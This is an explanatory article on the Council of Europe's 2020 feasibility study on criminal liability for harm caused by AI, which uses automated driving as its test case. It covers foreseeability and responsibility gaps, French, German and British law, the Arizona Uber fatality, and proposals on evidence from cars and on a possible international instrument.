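# The Council of Europe's 2020 feasibility study on artificial intelligence and criminal law

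## Why the Council of Europe studied AI and criminal law

A Council of Europe working group completed its 15-page feasibility study on artificial intelligence (AI) and criminal law on 4 September 2020. Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law at the University of Basel, led the drafting as general rapporteur. *Feasibility Study on a Future Council of Europe Instrument on Artificial Intelligence* (Gless, 2020) considers whether European states should negotiate common rules on criminal responsibility for harm that AI systems cause, using automated driving as the test case. No such rules existed at regional or international level at the time.

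### The Council of Europe and its legal instruments

The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg that promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union and from the European Council, the EU institution where heads of state or government meet. The Council of Europe had 47 member states in 2020 and has had 46 since it excluded Russia in 2022. All EU countries belong to it, according to the Council of Europe, and every member has signed the European Convention on Human Rights.

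The European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC, after its French name) is the Council of Europe's intergovernmental committee on criminal law. Its members are government delegates, many of them from justice ministries and prosecutors' offices. It first met in the summer of 1958 and has since overseen more than 40 conventions, according to the Council of Europe's *About the European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC)*, including the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It answers to the Committee of Ministers, where member governments make the organisation's decisions.

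The CDPC can prepare either a convention or a recommendation. A convention is a treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. In criminal law, it typically requires those states to make certain conduct an offence in domestic law, and their own courts try the cases. A recommendation advises governments without binding them. As the organisation's legal adviser, Polakiewicz explained in *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century* that recommendations are generally easier to draw up, need no ratification and take effect for all member states at once. The organisation therefore often uses them for new technologies, when the right response is still uncertain. A recommendation can also be a first step towards a treaty, as happened with cybercrime.

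### Fault, foreseeability and the human driver

For serious offences, the prosecution must normally prove fault as well as harm. The two main forms of fault are intent and negligence. People act with intent if they mean to cause the harm or knowingly bring it about, and they are negligent if they fail to take due care against a harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

Criminal liability is fairly easy to establish when someone uses a machine to cause harm intentionally. In the programme for the Council of Europe's *Thematic Session on Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law* (2018), the organisers treated it as settled that someone who knowingly uses a robot to hurt another person is liable. Negligence is harder, because nobody can fully predict what a self-teaching system will do. In the introduction to the Council of Europe's *Questionnaire Concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal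 Justice* (2019), the working group explained that one could argue either that no human is responsible, since the machine acted "on its own", or that any producer knows such a machine may some day cause harm and should therefore answer for whatever it does.

How often developers would be convicted depends on how specific the foreseen harm has to be. If a developer only needs to have been able to foresee some accident, almost every developer of a self-driving car risks conviction, because none can rule out an accident. If the developer must have been able to foresee the particular accident that happened, convictions will be rare. A case in which an AI system causes serious harm but no person meets the conditions for criminal liability is called a responsibility gap.

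The premise about self-teaching machines needs a qualification. Manufacturers normally "freeze" the safety-relevant functions of a driving system before building it into a car model, so the system does not go on learning on public roads. Gless made this point in the group's *Assessment of the Answers to the Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adding that the system must still adapt to each situation. The 2020 study repeats much of the surrounding passage in a footnote but omits the sentence about freezing. The omission matters somewhat for the argument, because a developer can test a frozen system at length before sale, and its errors, though still hard to predict, are easier to understand than those of a machine that changes as it drives.

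Civil liability determines who pays for a loss. Under strict liability, an injured pedestrian can often recover damages from a car's owner, insurer or manufacturer without proving that anyone was at fault. Gless reported that member states may accept strict liability for compensation but reject punishment without fault. A fatal crash can therefore lead to compensation for the victim's family without anyone being convicted. The working group left civil liability aside and focused on criminal liability. It also accepted that criminal law is a last resort, fit only for serious harm or serious breaches of duty.

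How much a human driver can be blamed depends on how much of the driving they still do. The car industry measures this on the SAE J3016 scale, which runs from 0 to 5, and the study mainly covers levels 2 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | All of the driving |
| 1 | Assists with individual tasks | The driving, with some help |
| 2 | Carries out the driving tasks | Monitoring the system and overruling it if necessary |
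| 3 | Drives while activated | Responding to a takeover request, the signal to resume driving |
| 4 | Drives, and limits the danger itself if the human does not respond | Varies with the system |
| 5 | Drives without a human driver | Nothing |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is the difficult one for criminal law. A level 2 driver who looks away has neglected a duty. At level 3 the system can operate without the driver watching, and where national law also permits the driver to look away, a prosecutor can hardly base a negligence case on inattention alone.

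### From concept paper to working group

The CDPC began work on AI in 2017. In a concept paper of 16 October 2018, the Council of Europe (2018) proposed a two-year project on automated vehicles with a budget of about 765,000 euros. The paper's main example was a death in Arizona in March 2018, when a test car in automated mode struck a woman crossing the road, the first pedestrian known to have died in this way. An operator was in the car, and the paper listed the operator, the manufacturer and whoever had permitted the tests as possibly to blame, without choosing among them. It also cited accidents with assisted or autonomous vehicles in Germany, Norway and Switzerland. The Council of Europe's case for acting at European level was that cars cross borders, and that states with different rules would find it hard to help one another with prosecutions.

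The plan had four outputs:

- a questionnaire to member states, with an analysis of the replies
- an international conference on common criminal law standards
- an expert group to draft an instrument
- a second conference to launch the instrument

The first conference was formally meant to decide whether an instrument was needed. But the paper gives the project's overall outcome as the establishment of an international instrument, and the plan ends with a launch event, so the project had largely assumed the need that the study was assessing.

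A thematic session followed in Strasbourg on 28 November 2018. The programme listed law professors, government officials and a speaker from the carmaker Renault. The session covered an introduction to AI, the state of national law, criminal law "without a human actor", and gathering evidence across borders. Gless's closing remarks were more cautious than the concept paper. Gless (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on CDPC Work*, said that legal tools for dealing with AI were in principle already available, and that contract, insurance, administrative and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) had to be considered alongside criminal law. She also warned that existing models of liability might prove inadequate. She suggested that a group of experts start by "mapping the ground".

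The CDPC agreed at the same plenary meeting. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2018), it set up a small working group in which 15 member state representatives would work with several academic experts. The group was to review existing rules and identify future challenges, above all on criminal liability and on licence conditions for marketing and using products equipped with AI. It was also to propose possible action, including new standards.

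Fewer people came to the first meeting, in Paris on 27 March 2019. The Council of Europe's *Report* (2019) lists experts from ten states and six scientific experts, including Gless; two people from each group sent apologies. The group elected Gless as chair. Some delegations asked whether the work should be confined to cars. Gless replied that current criminal law falls short on automated driving in particular. The meeting also heard that some states are wary of legislating where no concrete cases have arisen. Driving had already produced such cases, and the group kept it as the example while allowing for others, such as robots in health care.

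The timetable that Gless brought to Paris, set out in *Working Paper II* (Gless, 2019), was to start work on an instrument in early 2020, hold the international conference in June and finish a draft instrument by the autumn. None of this happened on schedule. By September 2020 the group had produced a feasibility study, and Gless's conclusion to it still listed the conference among the next steps.

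### What the questionnaire could show

The group's main research was its May 2019 questionnaire. Many of the eleven questions have boxes to tick, because the secretariat wanted closed questions that ministries could answer easily. Several are based on one hypothetical case, a car on autopilot whose driver must be ready to take over within 20 seconds.

The first three questions are about existing law and planned reforms. The next four are about the grading of fatal road offences, the elements of negligence, strict liability, and risks that society accepts for the sake of their benefits. On negligence, a ministry could tick one or more of foreseeability, preventability, recklessness, violation of a duty of care and gross violation of a duty of care. Three more questions are about data from the car as evidence, and the last is about the digital tools that authorities use to enforce road safety.

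Thirty-six of the 47 member states replied, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Russia and Turkey. That is 77 per cent, a good response rate for a technical survey of governments. The eleven that did not reply include the Netherlands, as well as the United Kingdom, Ireland and Cyprus, the members with the strongest roots in English common law. Gless noted that the United Kingdom traditionally takes a slightly different approach to strict liability, so the finding that member states reject punishment without fault comes from a sample without the country most likely to qualify it.

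Gless wrote the assessment with the working group. Its date is uncertain. The study gives its publication date as 21 October 2019, but the document itself is dated 7 November and counts replies received by 12 November. A more serious problem is that the assessment draws on both the replies and the group's own discussions, and does not always separate the two. It also seldom gives numbers. It reports that "some" states take one view and "others" another, without a tally for each question, so readers cannot check how widely governments held a given position.

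The survey is good evidence of what ministries report about their law, such as whether a statute on automated driving exists, whether a reform is under way, and which elements of negligence the law recognises, but weak evidence of how courts would rule. A ministry that ticks "foreseeability" confirms that its law requires it, but a judge still has to decide whether a particular engineer could have foreseen a particular car's braking error, and by 2019 judges had decided very few such cases. Officials' predictions about the imagined crash are informed, but they do not bind courts.

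The questionnaire is weaker still as evidence of what governments wanted. None of the eleven questions was about whether a state would welcome an international instrument. In the assessment, Gless and the group cited the high response rate and the detail of the replies as signs of interest, and reported that the group had agreed that the Council of Europe should prepare an instrument. In the study's conclusion, Gless went further and cited the questionnaire to present an instrument as "the wish of member states". Many states may well have wanted one, since delegates had other occasions to say so, but the questionnaire does not establish it.

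### The mandate of December 2019 and the layout of the study

The CDPC discussed the assessment at its plenary meeting of 3 to 6 December 2019 and put AI first on its list of priorities. It then instructed the group to study the scope and main elements of a future instrument, "preferably a convention" (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2019). The group reviewed the draft by teleconference on 10 July 2020 and replaced the word "convention" with "instrument" throughout, to leave the choice of form to the CDPC (Council of Europe, *Meeting Report*, 2020).

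The finished study has an introduction, four chapters and a one-page conclusion. The introduction recounts the project's history. Chapter 1 explains why AI causes trouble for criminal law, using automated driving as its example. Chapter 2 surveys existing law, with France and Germany as the main examples, and the work of other international bodies. In chapter 3, Gless and the group argue that an international instrument is necessary and that the Council of Europe is the right organisation to prepare it. Chapter 4, the longest, goes through the instrument's possible contents in the usual order of Council of Europe treaties, from purpose, scope and definitions through criminal liability and evidence to prevention, protection and monitoring.

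## Who is criminally liable when an automated car kills

The central problem the study addresses is the responsibility gap, which arises because negligence requires the harm to be foreseeable and nobody can foresee in detail how an automated driving system will fail.

### Foreseeability and the responsibility gap

To convict someone of negligent killing under German law and in many other civil law systems, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused the death, that the death was foreseeable, and that the defendant did not take due care.

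The difficult question is what the manufacturer could have foreseen. A manufacturer knows that its driving system will sometimes make mistakes. In the study, Gless gives the example of a car that misses a traffic sign and runs over a pedestrian. But the manufacturer usually cannot predict which sign the car will miss, or in what conditions. If the system relies on deep learning, in which software derives its own rules from large amounts of data, the engineers may be unable to explain the error even afterwards.

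Hence the dilemma in the questionnaire: either nobody is liable, or the manufacturer is in effect strictly liable for everything the car does.

In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (2023), Gless and Katalin Ligeti, a law professor at the University of Luxembourg, returned to the dilemma and rejected the conclusion that nobody is liable. They compared the operator of an AI system to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot escape liability by pointing out that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why they are kept locked up.

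A manufacturer that foresees errors but takes all due care to prevent them is not negligent, because foreseeability is only one element of negligence. The tiger comparison is also weaker on this point, since releasing a tiger benefits nobody, while selling an approved car is lawful and may reduce accidents overall. Gless and Ligeti accept this and suggest that manufacturers who comply with strict European Union (EU) safety standards could count as having fulfilled their duty of care, even though everyone knows that some risk remains.

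On this reading, the responsibility gap is narrower than the dilemma implies, because it includes only deaths in which the user followed the rules and everyone else took due care. Ordinary traffic also causes deaths for which no one is convicted, so whether the gap needs closing is a political question, as Gless acknowledged in the study.

### The national rules and the study's objections to them

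By 2019 only a few states had adopted or were planning general rules on automated driving. More regulated only tests, often case by case. States also differed on who counts as a driver. According to Gless in the 2019 assessment, some count the person behind the wheel, while others include remote operators or the holder of a test permit.

Austria lets drivers transfer certain tasks to authorised systems, but the drivers remain responsible at all times for resuming all driving tasks. Gless cited this in the assessment as a rule that leaves all responsibility with the driver. The wording is somewhat narrower, because a driver can have a duty to resume driving without being responsible for everything the car does in the meantime.

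Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a licensed system is driving. They must stay alert enough to take over immediately if the system prompts them, or if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer hold. The amendment left unclear how these rules affect a driver's criminal liability after an accident.

The French law of 2019 applied only to tests. Drivers were not criminally liable for offences committed while a properly activated system was driving and was informing them in real time that it could handle the traffic. They became liable again if they did not take over within a set time after a takeover request, or if they ignored the obvious fact that the conditions for using the system were not met. While the system was driving, the holder of the test permit paid any fines. If the car injured or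 killed someone, the permit holder was criminally liable only if there was a fault in how the system had been put into operation.

Gless and the working group identified two tendencies in the replies. In one, states keep all responsibility with the driver. The group objected that this can be unfair to a driver who followed every rule while the car was in automated mode, and reported that member states saw the problem too.

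Other states let drivers look away as long as they use the system properly and stay ready to respond. In those states, the group found a "legal vacuum" around fatal accidents in which the driver has complied with all the rules. It found another around how negligent a driver who does not respond properly must be to be convicted, since automatic liability would be unfair to people who lacked the time or the technical knowledge to follow the system's instructions.

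The French test regime partly addresses the first of these concerns, because someone other than the driver, the permit holder, can be held liable. A gap remains because the permit holder must also be at fault.

### How French, German and British law has changed

France extended its approach beyond tests with an ordinance of 14 April 2021. Drivers are not liable for offences that result from the car's driving while the system is in control and they are using it under the prescribed conditions. Drivers must remain able to respond to a takeover request, and they become liable again once the transition period ends. If someone is unintentionally killed or injured while the system is in control, the manufacturer can be liable, as the permit holder could be under the test regime, but the prosecution must still prove fault.

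Germany amended its Road Traffic Act again in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, can deactivate such a vehicle remotely. Prosecutors can therefore examine the supervisor's duties as well, but having a supervisor does not determine whether a particular death was foreseeable.

Britain, which did not answer the questionnaire, now has the most detailed rules of the three. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person who sits in position to control an authorised car while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. The immunity ends when the car has issued a transition demand (the Act's term for a takeover request) and the transition period has run out. It also does not cover, for example, users who deliberately interfere with the equipment so that the system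 works outside its authorised conditions. Users who take back control remain protected against the consequences of what the car did earlier if they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. The defence must prove that the person was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended.

The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. Users also commit an offence if they switch on the system when the car's dangerous condition would have been obvious to a competent and careful user.

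Much of this has yet to take effect. The UK government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Rules against marketing driver assistance as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

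Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxis in September 2026 with a driver ready to intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Popa explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that the law requires a driver because the cars have private hire licences and do not use the new permits. Fully driverless passenger services operate in several US and Chinese cities but had not launched in Europe by October 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

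### Working through the questionnaire's crash

In the questionnaire's hypothetical case, a country has just allowed cars with an autopilot on its highways. The driver must be ready to take over within 20 seconds, and a drowsiness detector monitors the driver's posture, face and eyes. In the first months, a local condition such as morning mist or blowing rubbish makes the cars brake unnecessarily. The manufacturer and its suppliers do their best to fix the fault, but everyone involved knows that the cars will need time to adjust. The working group then varied the facts of a fatal crash. It supplied no model answers, but the rules above indicate where a prosecution would be strong or weak.

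At 130 km/h, a car covers about 720 metres in 20 seconds. If it hits someone in that time, a driver who was entitled to look away has a good defence under the German and British approaches. The defence is stronger if the system didn't detect the victim and so never issued a takeover request. But Germany's rule on obvious circumstances could change the result, because a driver whose car has braked for no reason several times that morning may have to take over without a request.

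In one variation, the driver feels awake and rejects the drowsiness detector's suggestion to take a break. The specific warning helps the prosecution show foreseeability. In the study, Gless lists refusing to stop after such a warning among the typical cases of user fault. The prosecution would still have to show that a fully alert driver could have prevented the crash. Otherwise, ignoring the alert did not cause the death. A court would have to decide separately whether the alert is reliable enough to use as evidence.

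In another variation, engineers have tuned the sensors to ignore images of bags to stop the false braking, and the car fails to detect a person holding a bag at arm's length. The manufacturer's position is worse than in the general dilemma, where it knew only that the system might fail somehow. This time it chose to make the car ignore objects that people often carry, and a court could well find the resulting danger foreseeable. The case would then depend on how thoroughly the engineers had tested the change and whether they had a safer alternative.

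The manufacturer might reply that this was a socially accepted risk, which the law tolerates because the activity benefits society. The questionnaire's example is the airbag, which may very occasionally open at a pothole and kill a passenger but saves many more lives. According to the 2019 assessment, states disagree about this defence. Some accept it without an explicit legal basis, some have versions of it in their criminal codes, such as "justified economic risk", and others reject it or do not apply it to traffic crimes. Where the codes include it, the defendant must have done everything possible to prevent harm, and the defence may not apply if human lives are in danger, which could rule it out when an automated car kills someone. The airbag comparison is also imperfect, because a passenger shares in the benefit of an airbag, while the person with the bag never chose to use the automated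 car.

Gless and Ligeti expect the defence to become more important as automated driving becomes a normal part of life. Manufacturers that keep to the state of the art would then be liable only for preventable errors in construction, programming or operation. But they also say that a manufacturer has a continuing duty after sale to monitor its cars, investigate reports of malfunction and, if reprogramming does not solve the problem, take the car off the market. In the questionnaire's case, the manufacturer knows about the false braking and is still working on it. If the braking kills someone, the decision to leave the cars on the road may be easier to prosecute than the original design.

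In the last variation, the sensors were defective and the braking software had a severe fault, but nobody can prove which caused the death. Suppose a supplier made the sensors and a programmer at another firm wrote the software. Each can argue that the other's defect may have been the sole cause, so on ordinary principles of proof both could be acquitted of causing the death even if both were careless. According to the assessment, most member states seem to lack a concept of shared negligence in criminal law that would deal with this. Liability could extend much further in states with a very broad notion of complicity, where an accomplice's contribution need not have caused the result. If the manufacturer should have found both defects before selling the car, the case against it would be stronger than the case against the supplier or the programmer, because its failure to find them would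 have contributed to the death whichever defect was responsible.

### The Arizona prosecution

The main example in the Council of Europe's concept paper is a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road with her bicycle. In March 2019, the county attorney who had reviewed the investigation found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. She sent the case back to prosecutors in the Phoenix area to decide on any further charges, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

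Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Vasquez pleaded guilty before trial to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

The authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show and looking down. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the main cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of drivers, and found that the company had increased the risk by deactivating the car's automatic emergency braking. The automated driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly or recognise that she was moving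 into the car's path.

Gless and Ligeti use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that a human with little control over a machine takes the blame for its failure. The Arizona case only partly fits this description. Vasquez alone was convicted, although Uber had made decisions she could not change. But watching the road was her job, and the prosecution did not have to rely on an abstract duty to supervise. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial court had to rule on how to divide responsibility between her and the company. The case is also little help in judging a level 3 driver who is legally entitled to look away.

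### New offences and a benchmark for negligence

The study raises two basic questions for member states, including whether ordinary negligence covers all blameworthy conduct. States could agree on what would trigger a criminal investigation, such as a specific form of negligence, a certain extent of harm or a level of automation. They could also create new offences, such as dangerous interference with traffic by hacking, or speeding caused by faulty training of a speed assistant, which then accelerates in a residential area for no plausible reason. The 2019 assessment adds the failure to monitor a product after it enters the market.

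New offences could remove some of the difficulties raised by the questionnaire's crash. If carelessly training a driving system were an offence in itself, prosecutors would not need to prove that the training caused a death or that anyone could have foreseen that death. Britain's offence of using an automated car in an obviously dangerous state already works this way for users. But such offences are hard to define. Singapore's Penal Code Review Committee proposed in 2018 to punish people who knowingly fail to take reasonable steps when a computer program under their care is likely to injure someone. Courts would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, which would bring back much of the uncertainty about negligence.

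### Liability when the user obeyed every instruction

The study's other question is whether a producer or AI service provider could in principle be liable for harm that occurs when the system acted fully autonomously or the user did everything right. It also covers how negligent the producer or provider must have been, and how serious the damage must be, for liability to arise. Gless and the group mention incorrect map data and the design of a dangerous system as possible cases. They also suggest a framework for harm that results from several people's failures to take care.

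Some lawyers look to corporate criminal liability for a model, because it already allows courts to punish something other than a human being. Gless considers the parallel "not obvious". Companies are legal persons in every member state, but some states, such as Germany, still do not hold them criminally liable. In most countries, a company's liability also depends on wrongdoing by a human who represents it, and there is no such wrongdoing when a car kills although everyone took due care. The model therefore does little to close the responsibility gap, whether a state applies it to the robot or to the manufacturer. Most member states also do not include traffic crimes in their corporate liability rules.

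The study rules out punishing the robot itself. No member state was considering legal personality for robots in criminal matters, and all of them tie criminal liability to intent or culpable negligence, which only a natural person can have. This position was firmer than in the 2019 assessment, where the group still mentioned possibly evaluating "e-personhood". Gless and Ligeti add that a driving system can learn to read a traffic sign but cannot grasp what it means to have rights and obligations, and that courts cannot make it suffer a punishment.

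The study lists options on both of its questions for member states to discuss, but does not choose among them. That was reasonable for a document meant to prepare negotiations, but governments received no proposed rule to accept or reject.

Gless and Ligeti went further in a 2023 article, proposing to derive the duties of care from existing EU rules. These require manufacturers to test a system before sale and monitor it afterwards, and require drivers to respond to takeover requests. Breaching these duties could lead to prosecution if someone is hurt, while compliance could protect the manufacturer. This would give engineers and prosecutors a clearer standard than general negligence, but it would leave some deaths unpunished and depends heavily on the quality of the technical rules. Gless also led the work on the study, so the article develops her earlier analysis and doesn't independently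 support it.

Gless and Ligeti also argue that the EU should set minimum rules on criminal liability. The EU treaties allow this where it is essential to carrying out a policy in an area that the EU has harmonised, and the EU already approves automated cars for its whole market. They reject the objection that the EU should try administrative penalties and civil liability first, arguing that the possible harm is too serious to wait for those to fail. National resistance may be harder to overcome. The European Commission proposed a common blood alcohol limit for drivers in 1988, but some member states objected and it eventually settled for a recommendation.

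## The instrument the study proposed

Gless and the working group made a similar case for the Council of Europe three years before she and Ligeti called for EU rules. They proposed a general framework within which each state would write its own law, without replacing national systems of criminal liability. They also listed what the framework might contain.

### The case for common rules

An automated car may cross a border without detecting that the law has changed. In the 2019 assessment, Gless and the group imagined a driver who has a stroke halfway across the Pont de l'Europe, the bridge over the Rhine from Germany to France. The lane-keeping assistant steers the car on to the French side, where it hits a pedestrian. In another example, a car with faulty map data fails to detect that it has entered a new country, drives too fast and kills someone.

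These examples are less persuasive than they look. A driver who enters France has to obey French law, and states already have rules on which of them may prosecute. Gless and the group conceded this, though they doubted that people used to borderless travel would find the results convincing. The stroke would also raise the same question of fault if the whole journey had been in France. The border matters more when one country lets drivers look away and its neighbour does not, because drivers may continue a habit abroad that is lawful at home.

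Gless also argued that common rules would give citizens and manufacturers legal certainty, and would spare courts from settling the law case by case. The degree of certainty would depend on how detailed the rules were. If each state still defined negligence for itself, manufacturers would face nearly as many different laws as before.

The argument from evidence is stronger. After a fatal crash, the data may be in another country, and prosecutors need that country's help to get it. As Gless explained in her March 2019 working paper, a state traditionally refuses to help prosecute conduct that it does not treat as a crime. EU states have relaxed this "dual criminality" rule among themselves, but it generally still applies across the Council of Europe. If one state regards a carmaker's conduct as a socially accepted risk and its neighbour regards it as negligence, the first may withhold the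 evidence. States can't solve this by reforming their laws separately, unless their reforms happen to go in the same direction.

Gless and the group also responded to the objection that the technology was too new to regulate. They argued that an international framework could guide the technology's development, that questions of criminal liability were already arising, and that an instrument would take at least several months to prepare.

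The estimate of "several months" was far too optimistic. According to the Council of Europe, when the drafting committee first met in November 2021, some delegations still thought it might be too early to work on a binding text. The time needed is a good reason to start talks early but a weaker one to settle binding rules early, because treaties are slow to amend and by 2020 courts had decided very few cases from which to judge which rules were needed.

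### The evidence that governments wanted an instrument

The questionnaire that Gless cited for "the wish of member states" had no question on a new instrument, even in draft. The Council of Europe's *Draft Questionnaire Concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2019), prepared for the Paris meeting in March, covered only existing law on this point, with a question on whether the Budapest Convention was effective. Yet the Council of Europe recorded that Carlo Chiaromonte, the head of its criminal law division, told the meeting that the replies would inform the decision on whether to draft a legal instrument such as a convention.

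The replies were mixed on the most relevant points. According to the 2019 assessment, some states seemed to think traditional rules were sufficient, while accepting that new hazards might emerge, and some preferred to wait for the technology to develop. Gless and the group also reported agreement that states would need new rules, at the latest when "cars drive by themselves". But a government could agree with that and still prefer to wait, since no such car was on sale in 2020, or to write the rules on its own.

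At the July 2020 meeting, Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe's director for information society and action against crime, said that most member states clearly wanted a binding instrument. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting gives no figures or source for this. Kleijssen may have been relying on conversations with delegations, or on the CDPC's decision of December 2019, in which the committee expressed a preference for a convention. That decision is better evidence of what states wanted than the questionnaire replies, because government delegates made it after discussing them. But the Council of Europe's record of the decision does not give the number of delegations in favour, and a committee can order a feasibility study without committing itself to the result.

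By contrast, a survey on victims' rights had found no consensus on the need for a new instrument, according to the Council of Europe. The Bureau of the CDPC, the small group that steers the committee's work, discussed an analysis of the 26 replies in October 2019.

The secretariat eventually asked directly whether a convention on AI and crimes was needed, in the Council of Europe's *Draft Questionnaire Concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2025). Belgium, which had also answered in 2019, replied that such a convention was not necessarily needed, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The reply suggests that the group could not take support for granted, but it is not evidence of Belgium's view in 2019, because the treaty in question was broader than the one in the study.

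### Purposes, exclusions and definitions

Gless and the group gave the instrument four purposes, which member states could amend:

- to provide an international framework for national law on AI and criminal liability, particularly in automated driving
- to encourage states to legislate on the basis of common principles
- to prepare for problems of evidence, and to secure fair trials and effective international co-operation
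- to ensure that AI develops in accordance with the fundamental rights that Council of Europe instruments protect

The last of these goes well beyond criminal law. It is close to the task of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which the Committee of Ministers had instructed to examine a general legal framework for AI. Participants in the July 2020 meeting noted that CAHAI might produce a general convention, and that the criminal law instrument could be one of several specific texts supplementing it.

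The instrument would not cover legal personality for robots, or civil and administrative liability, which come under separate areas of law. It would also exclude the armed forces. Gless's reason is that citizens' criminal liability arises only in civilian uses of AI, which is doubtful because soldiers can also commit crimes. Elsewhere, the study gives the better reason that the Council of Europe does not deal with military defence.

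Another exclusion was AI used by the justice system itself, including predictive policing, facial identification, risk assessment and uses in prisons. Gless and the group explained that other bodies were already studying the subject, but the decision they cited covers only prisons and probation, not police or courts. In it, the CDPC's Bureau asked the Council for Penological Co-operation, which advises on those two services, to study their use of AI. Another Council of Europe body was examining predictive policing, as the group had heard in Paris, so the wider exclusion was defensible, though the study does not give this reason.

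Gless and the group left cybersecurity to the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention. Some delegations had objected in July that excluding cybersecurity and data protection could lead to conflicting rules, and the final text excludes only cybersecurity. Even this narrower exclusion is hard to reconcile with the study's suggestion of a new offence of endangering traffic by hacking.

The study had no agreed definition of AI to build on. Its working definition, from Gless's 2019 working paper, describes AI as a bundle of techniques, such as logic, statistics and computer science, that aims to let a machine imitate or surpass human cognitive abilities. That would include an ordinary chess program. The definition was good enough for discussion but is too loose for a criminal offence, because people must be able to tell what is punishable.

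The definition of "robot" includes software with no physical body. "E-evidence" covers only data that arises automatically when humans and AI systems work together, so it leaves out emails and most other electronic evidence. Gless and the group pointed out that an instrument on driving alone could avoid much of the difficulty by relying on technical standards for its definitions.

### Evidence from the car

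To establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash, a prosecutor will probably need data from the car, a kind of data the study calls machine evidence. The manufacturer, a service provider or a cloud company may hold it, possibly abroad. That company may also be a suspect, with an interest in withholding anything that points to a fault in its system, and it may be able to invoke trade secret laws.

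Gless and the group suggested a compulsory recording device, often called a black box. According to the 2019 assessment, states that regulated automated driving generally required one already, and in Austria and Germany the authorities that monitor road traffic could obtain the data on request. Under the instrument, states would co-ordinate the requirement and help one another obtain the data when the device had left the country where the offence took place. Manufacturers would have to disclose the necessary codes, the settings of machine-learning systems and the training data, with judicial authorities overseeing the process.

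A recorder can show whether the system was on, whether it issued a takeover request and how quickly the driver responded. It is much less likely to show why the system failed to recognise a pedestrian. Experts would need the settings and training data to work that out, and with deep learning even those might not explain the failure.

The duty to disclose is the most ambitious part of these proposals, and the group had collected little information on it. The March 2019 draft questionnaire mentioned disclosure of source code as a possible safeguard for forensic tools. The version the Council of Europe sent out in May left out source code, though it covered encryption and whether carmakers must supply readable data. At the Paris meeting, the group had discussed manufacturers that refuse to share data and decided it was too early to ask governments about such refusals.

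Courts also need to know whether the data is reliable. They have rules for proving that a driver was speeding or drunk, but none for explaining how a car classified a driver as drowsy. Manufacturers design drowsiness alerts to warn drivers, and a prosecutor who relies on one in court is using it for a purpose for which it was never fully tested. Gless calls this "function creep" in a later book chapter, *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice*.

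Her example of what can go wrong comes from Denmark, where prosecutors used telephone companies' records to show where people had been. In 2019 it emerged that the data was flawed, partly because some companies had changed how they processed it without the police knowing. The authorities ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, and several people left prison as a result. Most of the errors were human, so the case illustrates the danger of relying on commercial data in general. A drowsiness alert would be even harder to check because it includes a judgement about a person as well as a measurement.

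Most states wanted to rely on existing safeguards, such as the rights to call a defence expert and to contest incriminating evidence. Gless and the group doubted these would be enough. The European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to examine witnesses against them, but a defendant cannot cross-examine a drowsiness detector. In her working paper, Gless suggested that this right could be a starting point for demanding the source code and training data. She also thought that adversarial trials, in which the parties test each other's evidence, offered better methods for this than inquisitorial trials, in which judges lead the inquiry. The United Kingdom and Ireland, where trials are adversarial, did not answer the questionnaire, so the survey lacks some of the most useful experience.

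The study lists the right to silence and the right to private life as matters to address, but does not explain how they would apply. Drivers can refuse to answer police questions, but they cannot stop a car from recording their eye movements if the system works only while it monitors them. The 2019 assessment reported that states accepted the need to store data but did not deal with self-incrimination.

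Gless and the group were concerned that existing rules on trade secrets might not adequately protect either defendants or companies. They did not propose a way to balance the two sides' interests. Judicial oversight might allow a compromise in which a court lets experts for both sides examine the code in confidence.

### Prevention, licences and monitoring

The instrument might also require companies to be open about which AI systems they deploy and how these work, and users to take training. Driving schools, for instance, could teach automated driving as part of the licence. Training would help drivers who lack the technical knowledge to follow a system's instructions, a problem the group had identified in the replies. It would also make it easier to convict a trained driver who ignored the instructions.

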